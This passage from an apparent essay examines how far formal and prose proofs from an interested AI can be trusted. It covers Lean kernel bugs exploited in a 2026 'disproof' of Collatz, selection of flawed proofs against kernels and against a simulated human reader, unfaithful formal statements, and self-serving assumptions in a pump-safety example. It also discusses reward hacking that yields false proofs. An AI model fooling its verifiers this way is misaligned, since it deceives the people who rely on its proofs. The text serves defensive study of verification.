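Four months earlier, checks of this kind had failed. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in Lean, produced with the help of AI. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. The "disproof" contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda accepted it.

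The disproof established nothing, because it relied on two unrelated bugs, as Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Lean's kernel omitted one necessary check and nanoda omitted a different one, so both accepted the disproof. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, the statement that is never true. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a kernel that accepts a proof of False can be made to accept any theorem. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

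Comparator would not have helped against the Collatz bug, because the fault lay in the proof object itself, and exporting a bad proof object to a data file does not fix it. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warned that the bug worked even against people who used comparator. This made it worse than another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Lean's developers had repaired six days before the Collatz fix. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that exploiting the earlier bug took a hostile program running alongside the kernel, and comparator already protected its users from such programs.

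An up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the disproof, since its developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported Lean's. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the public report about nanoda. If it had, a presenter could have learned how to fool anyone who hadn't updated from the same report that careful users relied on to know they should update. Lean4lean offered no extra protection because it had the same bug as Lean's own kernel, on which Carneiro had based the relevant part.

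Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used a model specialised in cybersecurity to find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, all of which nanoda caught. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), the notes for a release on 21 August, describes a later bug that allowed a proof of False, for which OpenAI's internal models generated an exploit. Both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted the false proof, although Lean's developers believed that lean4lean would have rejected it. Rocq has had bugs too, including some that people found using Claude earlier in 2026.

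The episode started an argument about whether extra kernels are worthwhile. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), who created the proof assistant Isabelle, knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. He compared storing proofs for a second check to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first car breaks down, that the spare doesn't start either. De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, gave a partial answer in Selsam's bugs, which nanoda did catch. But those bugs came from a deliberate search, not from a proof submitted as genuine. The record for 2026 suggests that a second kernel stops most, but not all, false proofs that get past the first.

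### Selection against the checker

The earlier calculation gave a confirmed proof full weight because P(shows E | not-H), the chance of seeing such a proof if the conclusion is false, was zero. A bug in the kernel makes that chance positive. Its size depends on how the presenter obtained the proof.

Suppose that one faulty proof in a million gets past a kernel. An author who makes a single honest mistake has a one-in-a-million chance of its going unnoticed. A presenter who generates ten million different faulty proofs, and shows whichever one passes, succeeds with probability

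1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^(10⁷)

which is more than 99.99 per cent. The kernel is the same in both cases, but the presenter has selected a proof for its ability to pass. Selection is therefore back. Where a presenter with a list picks the facts that favour the conclusion, this one picks the errors that the checker can't see.

A second kernel helps a great deal against blind search. If its bugs are as rare as the first kernel's and independent of them, only one faulty proof in a trillion passes both, and ten million attempts have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing one that does. But the Collatz disproof did not come from blind search. A presenter who knows of one bug in each kernel can write a proof that exploits both, so the rarity of the bugs hardly matters. When two kernels share a bug, as Lean's kernel and nanoda did in August, the presenter needs to find only that one.

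The engineer's odds on the pump's safety then depend partly on the AI's skill at breaking proof assistants. Suppose she starts at even odds. If the software is safe, she thinks the AI had a 1 in 2 chance of finding a real proof. If it isn't, she thinks the AI had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a false proof that all her kernels accepted. Once the proof passes, her odds are 500 to 1 that the software obeys the limit. They would be higher if the proof came from a source with no interest in the answer or no skill at finding bugs. The AI's motive therefore still lowers her confidence, but only slightly in this example.

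This discount is also easier to estimate than the one for a list of facts. The engineer would need to know about pumps, hospitals and the manufacturer to work out what the forty facts about the pump leave out. A kernel bug would be in a public program that thousands of people use, so experts who know nothing about pumps can look for it long before the AI makes its case.

An AI could exploit a bug without any plan to deceive. Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass a test and makes similar outputs more likely. If a model happens to produce a false proof that passes, training will lead it to produce more of them. In slides from the spring of 2026, de Moura predicted that such systems would find every shortcut, and called the kernel "the one thing they can't fake". The disproof in July showed that he was too optimistic about the kernel.

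So far there is no sign that models exploit bugs in proof checkers of their own accord. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), he dismisses the apparent exceptions as publicity stunts in which people made the agent look sneaky. This is fairly good evidence about ordinary models, because clumsy attempts would usually fail in one kernel or another and somebody would notice. It is weaker evidence about a very capable presenter, since a false proof that passed every kernel would look like any other theorem.

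### More kernels, and kernels with proofs of their own

Lean's developers responded partly by adding kernels. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that since October 2026 Lean has come with four kernels besides its own, and that a single command runs them all on a project. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, gives each checker a collection of valid and invalid proofs and ranks the checkers primarily by how many invalid proofs they accept. By early December, 36 checkers were taking part, and the trick behind the Collatz disproof is now one of the tests.

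Using more kernels makes it less likely that they all share a gap, but can't rule it out. Breitner thought the real fix was a verified checker, one proven never to accept a false theorem. Carneiro had been working towards this for years with lean4lean, but Breitner looked for something quicker.

The first attempt, begun with Claude on 30 July, was a checker that justified each of its steps in a simpler logical system. A bug in the checker could do no harm, because the simpler system would reject the bad step. The checker handled a good part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use.

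Con-leche, which came next, has one proof that covers every run. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, they have a model in set theory, which is a way of reading them as statements about sets that makes them all true. No such model could make False true, so con-leche can never accept a proof of False. This rules out mistakes in how the kernel is programmed, such as the Collatz bug. The theorem also answers the deeper worry that Lean's logic might itself contain a contradiction. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

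The guarantee assumes that set theory is consistent, which hardly any mathematician doubts. It also covers only con-leche's source code, and the compiler, the program that turns this code into something a computer can run, could have bugs. To guard against this, Breitner had AI translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and then prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. A single compiler bug is very unlikely to affect both versions.

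The third weak point is partial circularity, because the proof about con-leche is itself a Lean proof, and Lean's official kernel checked it. If the proof depended on an undiscovered bug in that kernel, it would guarantee nothing. But to exploit this, a presenter would also need con-leche to have a real fault that its proof had wrongly ruled out, and would then have to find a false theorem that exploits that fault. This is much harder than finding a bug in an unverified kernel.

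Paulson would rather have less in the kernel. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated kinds of definition, and Paulson had heard that the Collatz bug came from one of them. Similar built-in features have caused several bugs in Rocq. Isabelle and the related systems HOL Light and HOL4 start from a few basic axioms and construct such definitions step by step, which is tedious for the developers but leaves far fewer places for a bug to do damage. These systems also don't need to store proof objects, because a feature of the programming language lets only the kernel's functions create a theorem.

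This is a good argument about accidental bugs, and HOL Light has a verified version, Candle. But a hostile presenter can attack the computer as well as the logic. As de Moura points out in the postmortem, someone who can run code on the checker's machine may be able to alter its memory, and then no rule inside the program is safe. With a proof object, the checker can move the proof to a clean machine as plain data, without the presenter's code, which is how the final checks on the Riemann proof worked. For a checker who distrusts the source, that separation seems worth the overhead. A system with both a small kernel and exportable proofs would be better still, and Lean's developers are now working on simpler kernels.

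Proof size could become the next problem. One recent Lean project, a proof of the general Courtade–Kumar theorem, runs to more than 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of over a billion. De Moura admits that the current way of running outside kernels won't cope with projects that big. A checker who can't run the check has to rely on someone who can, and should at least choose people with no tie to the presenter. The engineer's task is to check a proof about one pump program, which should be tiny by comparison, and she could probably run every kernel on it in an afternoon.

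The engineer can also recheck the proof later. A presenter who relies on a kernel bug has to commit to one file, while the kernels keep changing. The Collatz disproof stopped working three days after Kumar published it, at least for anyone who installed the updates. If she keeps the exported proof and rechecks it whenever a new kernel comes out, a false proof has to get past programs that did not exist when the AI wrote it.

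## Checking that the theorem is the claim, and that its premises hold

If every available kernel accepts the AI's proof about the pump, the engineer knows that one formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, warn mathematicians that this does not show that "the statement means what you think it means". The engineer also wants to draw a conclusion about the real pumps on her wards, which depends on more than Lean's axioms. The AI may have worded the statement, picked its assumptions and decided which theorem to prove, so its interests can affect the result even though the proof is sound.

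### Statements that do not mean what they appear to mean

Two lines of Lean can mislead a reader about what has been proved. In an example from *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025), the first line makes the plus sign between whole numbers mean multiplication. The second states the theorem 1 + 0 = 0, which now means 1 × 0 = 0, and Lean proves it by calculation. The kernel's check is correct, because 1 × 0 = 0 is true. The file compiles, the list of axioms looks normal, and a user who asks Lean to print the theorem sees "1 + 0 = 0". Rute proposed comparing such a proof with a reference statement written by someone else, as comparator now does.

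The comparison only helps if the reference statement is right, and honest people often get these wrong. Google DeepMind runs a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, and according to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), its contributors have corrected 291 that did not have the intended meaning. One definition was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, but it required an odd coefficient for every power of the variable, including powers above the polynomial's degree, where the coefficient is 0. Zero is even, so no polynomial met the definition, and any theorem beginning "every polynomial with odd coefficients" would have been automatically true.

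An audit of 100 statements from the collection found at least 14 unfaithful ones. Four were impossible to prove as written, and seven had shifted in meaning without becoming easier to prove. The other three were the dangerous ones because they were weaker than the intended claim, so a checker could accept a correct proof of one and wrongly conclude that the intended claim had been proved.

Weak statements are also easier to prove, so a search for proofs tends to find them. Suppose that 3 per cent of the formal statements of open problems are too weak, and that an AI can prove two-thirds of those but only 2 per cent of the faithful ones. Out of 1,000 statements, it will prove about 20 weak ones and 19 faithful ones, so about half of its proofs will be of the wrong theorem, even without any intent to deceive. These rates are invented, but the collection's maintainers see the same pattern in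 practice. They regularly run AI provers on the collection, and when they inspect the results they mostly find faulty statements.

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues the more than a thousand open problems Paul Erdős left behind. In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI from the company Harmonic, proved problem 124 in Lean. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a discussion among Lean users, Kevin Buzzard asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm the statement "before everyone goes crazy". Bloom replied that Erdős had asked two versions of the question. The AI had solved the easier one, and its proof seemed to have no bearing on the harder one in the original paper. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao as saying that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of a known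 result.

The proof was correct, and it answered a question that Erdős had asked in print. (The Lean statement contained an unintended extra hypothesis, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it.) The trouble was in Erdős's own wording, so comparing the Lean code with that wording would not have revealed it. Noticing it required knowing what the problem was for.

Sometimes a problem's wording allows more than one reading. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Bloom often had to work out the most sensible version of a problem himself. Problem 728 is about how far a + b can exceed n if a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Read literally, the problem allows a = b = n. Both products are then n! × n!, so the division is trivial and a + b exceeds n by n. The interesting question is whether the excess can be close to some multiple of log n, which is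 much smaller than n, while a and b stay clearly below n. Sothanaphan (2026) recounts in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* that the first AI proof, in January 2026, settled one reading of the problem, but commenters on Bloom's site judged this only a partial result. Two days later the same AI systems had proved the version the commenters had agreed on.

It is easier to check that a theorem states the intended problem when the person who posed the problem can answer questions, as Erdős, who died in 1996, no longer can. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that solved a problem of Ben Green's for real-valued functions. Green told the team that he had meant complex-valued functions. The agent eventually settled that version too, by proving that a suspected counterexample was valid.

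A mismatch can also arise with a research paper, because readers may assume that the attached Lean code proves the paper's main theorem. Xena's post on OpenAI's October papers, quoted in theHigherGeometer (2026), counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds about 38 cases in which the code does not even state the main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had supplied Lean code with some of the papers but had never said that the code proved their main theorems.

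The written argument may also differ from the one that Lean checked. OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down has a written version and a Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that the two do not correspond, and that an AI translating a proof into Lean can change the proof's meaning to make it compile. Even if they are right, the theorem stands, because Lean accepted a proof of it and the formal statement came from DeepMind's collection with only technical changes. But the Lean proof would then give readers no reason to trust the written argument.

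This suggests some precautions that take fairly little effort. The best is to use a statement that people wrote and criticised before the presenter had a proof to present, as mathematicians did when AI-assisted work produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. New definitions also need tests. When Tsoukalas and colleagues had an AI translate 492 conjectures about number sequences, they made the prover first show that each formal definition gave the sequence's known opening terms. A sudden, easy proof of a hard problem is also a good reason to reread the statement.

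### Reading the statement of the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge's 17-million-line proof left people with only about twenty lines to read. These contain Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis and the release's own statements, which are mostly about Dirichlet L-functions. These functions are relatives of the zeta function that help describe how primes fall into arithmetic progressions. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes clauses from the statements and uses Lean to prove what would change.

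The line about the zeta function makes two exceptions. The first is for −2, −4, −6 and so on. Zeta is zero at all of them and none has real part 1/2, so the statement would be false without this exception. The second, for s = 1, makes no difference. Zeta has no value at 1, but every function in Lean has a value everywhere, and Mathlib's construction gives about −0.977 there, which is not zero.

David Loeffler and Michael Stoll built the construction, which they describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). Loeffler's first announced statement of the Riemann hypothesis had no exception for 1 until Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value at 1 had been 0, that statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers, and someone could have published a valid Lean "disproof" of the Riemann hypothesis.

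The statements about Dirichlet L-functions needed more care because the release supplied them itself. One says that any zero with real part strictly between 0 and 1 has real part exactly 1/2. Replacing "greater than 0" with "at least 0" would make it false, because some of these functions have infinitely many zeros with real part 0. Restricting the altered statement to primitive characters would exclude most of those zeros, but it would still be false because of a zero at s = 0.

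If a clause excludes too little, the statement is false and an honest prover can't prove it. Excluding too much is worse for the checker, because the weaker statement can still be proved. If the theorem in the release had covered only zeros with real part between 0.1 and 0.9, it would have looked almost the same and passed every kernel, but been much weaker. Readers therefore had to confirm that mathematicians also exclude each zero the theorem excludes. Rubinstein published an explanation of why the five theorems are stated correctly, and anyone who knows the subject can repeat the check without asking Anthropic.

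The shorter proof of 25 November uses exactly the same text for its statements but a newer copy of Mathlib, in which some of the underlying definitions differ. Sutherland noted that nobody had formally checked that the two versions are equivalent. The Lean theorems in *The Twenty Lines* compile against both copies, which is some evidence that the versions are equivalent but does not prove it.

The belief that these lines express the Riemann hypothesis is thus defeasible, but it is very secure, because the lines are short and many experts with no stake in the answer have read them. A routine lemma in a preprint doesn't get that attention. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), Timothy Chow argues that an ordinary referee would find it much harder to match a Lean theorem to the one in a paper than to check the Lean statement of a famous conjecture. The engineer's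 statement about one model of pump is more like the preprint lemma, since she may be the only person who ever reads it.

### Premises about the world

A mathematical theorem can rest on axioms alone, but a theorem about a machine also rests on premises about how the machine behaves. Researchers who tested verified software have found how often such premises fail.

CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C, comes with a proof that the processor instructions it produces do what the C code specifies. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested it and other compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. If the same program gives different answers when compiled by two compilers, at least one compiler is wrong. Over three years, the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs across all the compilers.

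CompCert had a few bugs, but none where the proof applied. Some were in the front end, which first reads the C code and had not been verified at the time. Two others came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor. An instruction on that chip has room for only a 16-bit number, but the description omitted this limit, so CompCert could produce an instruction whose number was too large to fit. About six processor-years of testing found no bugs in the verified middle of the compiler, although every other compiler tested had bugs in that part.

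Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found a similar pattern in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep several computers in agreement, and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. Eleven were in the code connecting the verified program to the network, the disk and the rest of the operating system. Three were in the specifications and two in the verification tools. They found none in the distributed protocols that the developers had proved correct.

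Both studies are evidence in favor of proof, since the verified parts survived scrutiny that found faults in nearly everything around them. But a fault just outside the theorem can still crash a user's server. The developers had no reason to hide these faults and had simply not noticed them. An AI that knows more about the pump than the engineer, however, might know exactly which premise fails. It could correctly prove that the program never commands too high a rate while knowing that the motor sometimes runs faster than commanded.

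### Choosing the theorem and its assumptions

The presenter can also choose assumptions that suit the theorem. Suppose the AI offers a proof about the rate at which the pump really delivers the drug. Let x be the number of millilitres per hour by which the flow exceeds its target. Each second, the controller removes a fifth of the error, while outside events, such as a nurse lifting the pump above the patient, add a disturbance w:

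x(t + 1) = 0.8 · x(t) + w(t)

Suppose an excess of more than 10 is dangerous. The AI proves that if x starts at 0 and w stays between −2 and 2, x never exceeds 10. The proof is that x starts at 0, and if it is at most 10 now, then a second later it is at most 0.8 × 10 + 2 = 10.

The proof is valid, but the figure of 2 is just the largest bound for which the theorem is true and has nothing to do with hospitals. With a steady disturbance of 3, the error would be 3, then 5.4, 7.3, 8.9 and 10.1, passing the limit in the fifth second.

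An AI that wants the hospital to install the pump will therefore assume a bound of 2 whether real disturbances never exceed 1 or often reach 3. Because it is equally likely to offer the theorem in either case, the odds formula used earlier for selected reports implies that the theorem is no evidence that its own assumption holds. The AI might add a thousand hours of records in which the disturbance never exceeded 1.6. These records are some evidence for the assumption, but the evidence is defeasible, since a withheld log from an ambulance could show disturbances above 2.

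The engineer is better off choosing the bound herself. Before asking for a proof, she uses her own measurements to work out the largest disturbance she needs to cover. If she asks for a bound of 3, no proof exists for this controller, so the AI has to redesign it or admit that it can't do what she wants. Her measurements could still miss something, but the AI no longer decides what they include.

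She should also ask for a realistic example that meets all the assumptions at once. If the assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, so the theorem is true but useless. An AI could introduce contradictory assumptions without intending to. *What comes with cheap math?* describes a research project in which Claude checked every result in Lean. The post reports several large gaps between what the English text claimed and what Lean had verified, and warns that "it is easy to fudge things by adding assumptions".

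A theorem can have harmless assumptions and still prove less than it seems to. Lean (2026) gives the example of an AI that rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, and "proved the code correct". The displayed theorem states that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original, provided that the data fits within a chosen size limit. This guarantee is useful, but a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it. So the theorem doesn't show that the files get any smaller, or that the new program can open files compressed by other software. The AI's version also passed zlib's test suite, which is a different, defeasible kind of evidence.

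The same thing can happen with a collection of theorems. Suppose the AI proves twelve properties of the pump's software, such as that it never exceeds the nurse's limit and that it sounds an alarm when the tube is blocked. The engineer can accept each one at face value. But if she concludes from the twelve that the software is safe, she is relying on a list that the AI chose, as with the forty favourable facts. The AI might have left out a thirteenth property because the software lacks it. As proofs become easier to produce, a missing one becomes more suspicious, because the AI can no longer say that it would have taken years. However, the engineer will notice that a property is missing only if she thinks of it.

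OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result is an innocent example of choosing a theorem. The official prize problem lists four statements, and proving any one of them is enough. OpenAI proved two, both of which allow an outside force to act on the fluid. That was within the rules, but it doesn't follow that a fluid with no outside force on it can break down in the same way.

### Proposals to accept AI systems on proof

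Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, propose making proof the main safeguard against powerful AI. People would write down requirements, and AI would produce programs and hardware along with proofs that these meet the requirements. A simple checker would then verify the proofs. A sound checker won't accept a proof of something false, however intelligent the AI that wrote it, so people could use what the AI makes without understanding or trusting it. Tegmark and Omohundro consider this the only path to AI that is more capable than people and reliably under human control.

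In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) say that such a proof needs a world model, which describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then certifies that the AI meets the specification according to the model, or at least that the probability of failure is below some figure. In the pump example, the equation for x and the bound on w form the world model, and the limit of 10 is the specification.

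Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs are about symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which to prove things about the real world. Even with such rules, he argues, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. The problem is worst for the threats people worry about most, such as an engineered virus, because a proof of safety would need a model of human bodies and societies. He adds that a guarantee about a physical system would need continual inspection, because the system can change after the proof is finished. He also doubts that AI will improve the models enough to help before the dangers arrive.

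The proponents' framework already addresses much of this objection. Dalrymple and colleagues claim only that their certificate holds relative to the model, not that it gives certainty about the world. The model can also be cautious instead of exact. The pump proof, for example, covers every possible sequence of disturbances w up to 2, so it doesn't need to predict w. An AI system can also watch for events the model rules out and switch to a safer mode when it detects one. Tegmark and Omohundro would avoid some of the complexity by designing hardware and software whose properties are easy to prove, as engineers already do when they build a bridge to carry far more than its expected load.

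This is a good answer for a pump, a lock or a chip, where only a few measurable quantities matter. It is much weaker for an AI that talks to millions of people. A model broad enough to cover everything they might do with the AI's advice would probably allow some disaster whatever the AI said, so safety couldn't be proved. A narrower model would permit a proof, but somebody would have to justify the possibilities it left out. Dickson seems right about the threats he has in mind, but his argument doesn't count against using proof where the model can be simple.

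One part of the proponents' plan has advanced since 2024. As they expected, AI has made formal proofs much easier to produce, as the eleven-day proof of Fermat's Last Theorem showed. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that experts will not be able to review increasingly superhuman arguments informally, and that Lean-style proof reduces their job to "checking that the formal statement is the theorem we meant". For the Riemann hypothesis, that meant checking about twenty lines. The job also looks manageable for software such as zlib, as long as the checker notices what the theorem leaves out.

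Making proofs easy to produce does not make a world model true, however, and may make a bad one more convincing. An elaborate mathematical model used to be some evidence that its author had thought hard about the subject. *What comes with cheap math?* points out that AI can now produce one without that effort, and that Lean does not check whether a model describes the world well. If the AI under examination also writes the model, it can pick convenient assumptions, just as it picked the bound of 2, and the model may be too large for anyone to find them all.

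In a guaranteed-safe system, the step from the model and the program to the specification is deductive, so a checker can accept it at face value once the kernels have verified the proof. New facts could still overturn the belief that the model fits the world, that the specification covers every harm that matters, or that the machine in use is the one described in the proof. The checker needs evidence for these beliefs and has to ask who selected that evidence.

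Adding a monitor replaces one assumption with others. If the engineer had the pump stop whenever it detects a disturbance above 2, she would no longer need to assume that large disturbances never happen. But she would need to assume that the sensor works and that stopping is safe, which it may not be for a patient whose blood pressure depends on the drug.

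## Checking an argument by reading it

Most deductive arguments that need checking are written in prose. Suppose the AI had written its proof about the pump as an eight-page memo in English. A kernel can't check English, so the engineer would have to read the memo and decide for herself whether each step follows.

In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume observed that the rules of demonstration are certain but that people make mistakes in applying them. He concluded that "all knowledge degenerates into probability", so a reader should trust a proof only as far as the success rate of similar readings justifies. The chance of a mistake grows with the length of the argument. A reader who judges each step correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, with independent mistakes, has a 37 per cent chance of judging all of a thousand steps correctly.

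Being unsure of one's own reliability is not in itself a reason to lower the estimate of it. If the engineer thinks she is right 95 per cent of the time but isn't sure of the figure, it could as easily be too low as too high. So Hume was wrong when he went on to argue that doubts about the estimate, then about the estimate of that estimate, and so on, eventually leave no confidence. He himself thought that nobody could sincerely believe this sceptical conclusion. His first point is still a problem, though, because a presenter may be able to choose which mistakes the reader has a chance to make.

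### Learning from an author one does not trust

Easwaran (2009) argues in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* that mathematicians accept long proofs that probably contain errors, but refuse randomised tests that are much less likely to go wrong, because they want proofs to be transferable. A proof is transferable if a relevant expert becomes convinced just by considering its steps, without needing to know how the author found them. Someone who already believes the premises and sees that each step follows can learn the conclusion from a person they don't trust. Easwaran adds that the author's intentions play no part in this, whereas listeners in ordinary conversation rely on what the speaker intends them to believe.

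This argument for accepting a prose proof at face value applies only to a reader who can follow every step. Even mathematicians often can't. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry, runs to about 10,000 pages, and Easwaran notes that no one person has been able to follow all of it. When the engineer can't follow a step, she has to take someone's word for it, and she wanted to avoid taking the AI's.

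Mathematicians also accept proofs that contain mistakes. The philosophers Joshua Habgood-Coote and Fenner Tanswell call a proof fixable if experts could correct its errors without inventing significant new mathematics. Grigori Perelman's papers on the Poincaré conjecture contained incorrect statements and incomplete arguments, but the mathematicians who worked through them could fix the problems with Perelman's own methods, and he got the credit for the theorem. Strictly speaking, a proof like this isn't transferable, because readers need to supply something that isn't on the page. They accept it partly because they expect someone could fix whatever is wrong.

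Weatherall and Wolfson (2024), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, go further and argue that a proof can be valuable to mathematicians without being formally correct, since some failed proofs have taught them a great deal. That may be true of mathematics, but a hospital needs to know whether the pump stays within its limit, and a failed proof does not show that.

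### How often published proofs are wrong

Few people have counted errors in mathematics, and their counts measure different things. In *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers*, Lamport (2022) went through 84 reviews by George Bergman, an algebraist who read papers unusually carefully. Bergman had reported serious errors in 28 of the papers, or a third, and in 11 of those the result itself was wrong. The sample wasn't random, and all the papers were in Bergman's area of algebra.

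Software now makes larger counts possible. Rivin's *From Euler to Today* (2025) reports an automated check of more than 65,000 papers from the arXiv preprint server, with error rates between 3.6 and 13.6 per cent, depending on the field. *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a post on the mathematicians' blog Proofs and Prompts, describes a study of 656 papers, the oldest from January 2025 and the newest from July 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol searched for counterexamples to their main theorems. By its count, about 6 per cent of the papers had major errors and another 30 per cent had errors that were easy to repair. A search for counterexamples can't detect a bad proof of a true theorem, so the share of papers with flawed proofs is probably higher than these figures.

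Even the best journals print theorems that are false as stated. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 papers, and an AI audit found that seven of them had left out an assumption the theorem needed. Most of the missing assumptions were trivial, and experts would supply them without noticing.

In Lamport's sample, 17 of the 28 flawed papers had errors in the proof but, as far as Bergman reported, none in the result. Mathematicians usually have good reasons to believe a theorem before they finish proving it, so the theorem is often true even if the proof contains a mistake. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* similarly notes that errors in proofs are common, but that mathematicians more rarely reject an idea they have long accepted. But Bernstein's list of errors in published proofs, *Proof errors*, has an October 2026 entry with counterexamples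 to more than 30 published claims connected with the classification of finite simple groups.

The engineer can't assume that errors in an interested presenter's proof are harmless. An AI that would argue for the pump whether or not it was safe has no prior insight that makes its errors likely to be fixable, so if its proof has a gap, she has little reason to think that anyone could fill it.

### Three hundred attempts at one reader

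The earlier calculation for kernels applies to a human reader too, but with a much higher error rate. If she accepts a flawed proof with probability q, and her mistakes on different proofs are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A reader who catches 99 per cent of flawed proofs, which would be impressive, has a q of 1 per cent. If she checks 300 flawed proofs, she still has a 95 per cent chance of accepting at least one.

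Showing her all 300 proofs would make her suspicious, so the AI could test them on a model that imitates her and show her only the one that works best. Its chance of success then depends on how well the model predicts what she will miss.

As in the kernel example, she starts at even odds and gives the AI a 1 in 2 chance of finding a sound proof if the software is safe. She always accepts a sound proof, and if the AI has none, it tries flawed ones. If the AI has only one attempt, a proof that convinces her multiplies the odds on safety by about 50. With 300 attempts, the AI would convince her about 98 per cent of the time if the software is safe and 95 per cent of the time if it isn't, so the odds barely move, even though the memo she reads could be the same as after a single attempt.

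A second reader, like a second kernel, helps a great deal if the two make independent mistakes, because 300 attempts would then have only about a 3 per cent chance of fooling both. But people with the same training tend to share blind spots. If the engineer and her colleague both fail to notice when a proof skips a case, a presenter who knows this needs one attempt instead of 300. If all 300 attempts are rewordings of one bad argument, however, and she sees through it once, she will probably see through the rest.

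Readers miss some flaws because they save time in sensible ways. Seven mathematicians interviewed by Line Andersen about how they referee papers said they compared the outline with what they already knew and checked line by line only the parts that looked surprising. Bernstein's list quotes the mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky's complaint that a technical argument from a trusted author, if it resembles arguments known to be correct, "is hardly ever checked in detail". A presenter can therefore hide a flaw most easily in a step that looks routine.

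Experienced readers also rely on what *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) calls the "smell" of an argument. Human authors who lack good intuition tend to make superficial mistakes as well as deep ones, so readers can spot a bad proof early by its clumsiness. AI weakens this connection between superficial and deep mistakes. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, observes that models rarely make superficial mistakes, and that a paper can read well while containing a fundamental error that takes an expert a long time to find.

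Selection over many attempts can happen without any wish to deceive. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems and published results in 372 groups. Suppose the model failed on about 3,600 problems, and one failure in a hundred produced a flawed proof that looked good enough to publish. About 36 of the 372 groups, or one in ten, would then be wrong. The real rate is unknown. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company took down three papers within a day because a sign error had invalidated one and the other two relied on that paper's result.

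*The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) imagines an AI that writes 100 papers a day, of which 99 are correct. A mathematician would spend every day checking sound work and might still miss the one bad paper. The essay concludes that any error rate above zero makes such a tool unusable, and that ten papers a year with formal proofs would be worth more. This seems too strong, since mathematicians already work with a literature whose error rate is well above 1 per cent. But they manage this by giving some authors and results more attention than others, and it is hard to choose where to look when every paper comes from the same source and looks equally polished.

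### People and models grading AI-written proofs

The best evidence on expert readers comes from First Proof, a project that gives AI systems research problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not published. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested four systems on ten problems and collected 39 solutions. Thirty specialists graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them, and each solution had at least two graders. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor corrections.

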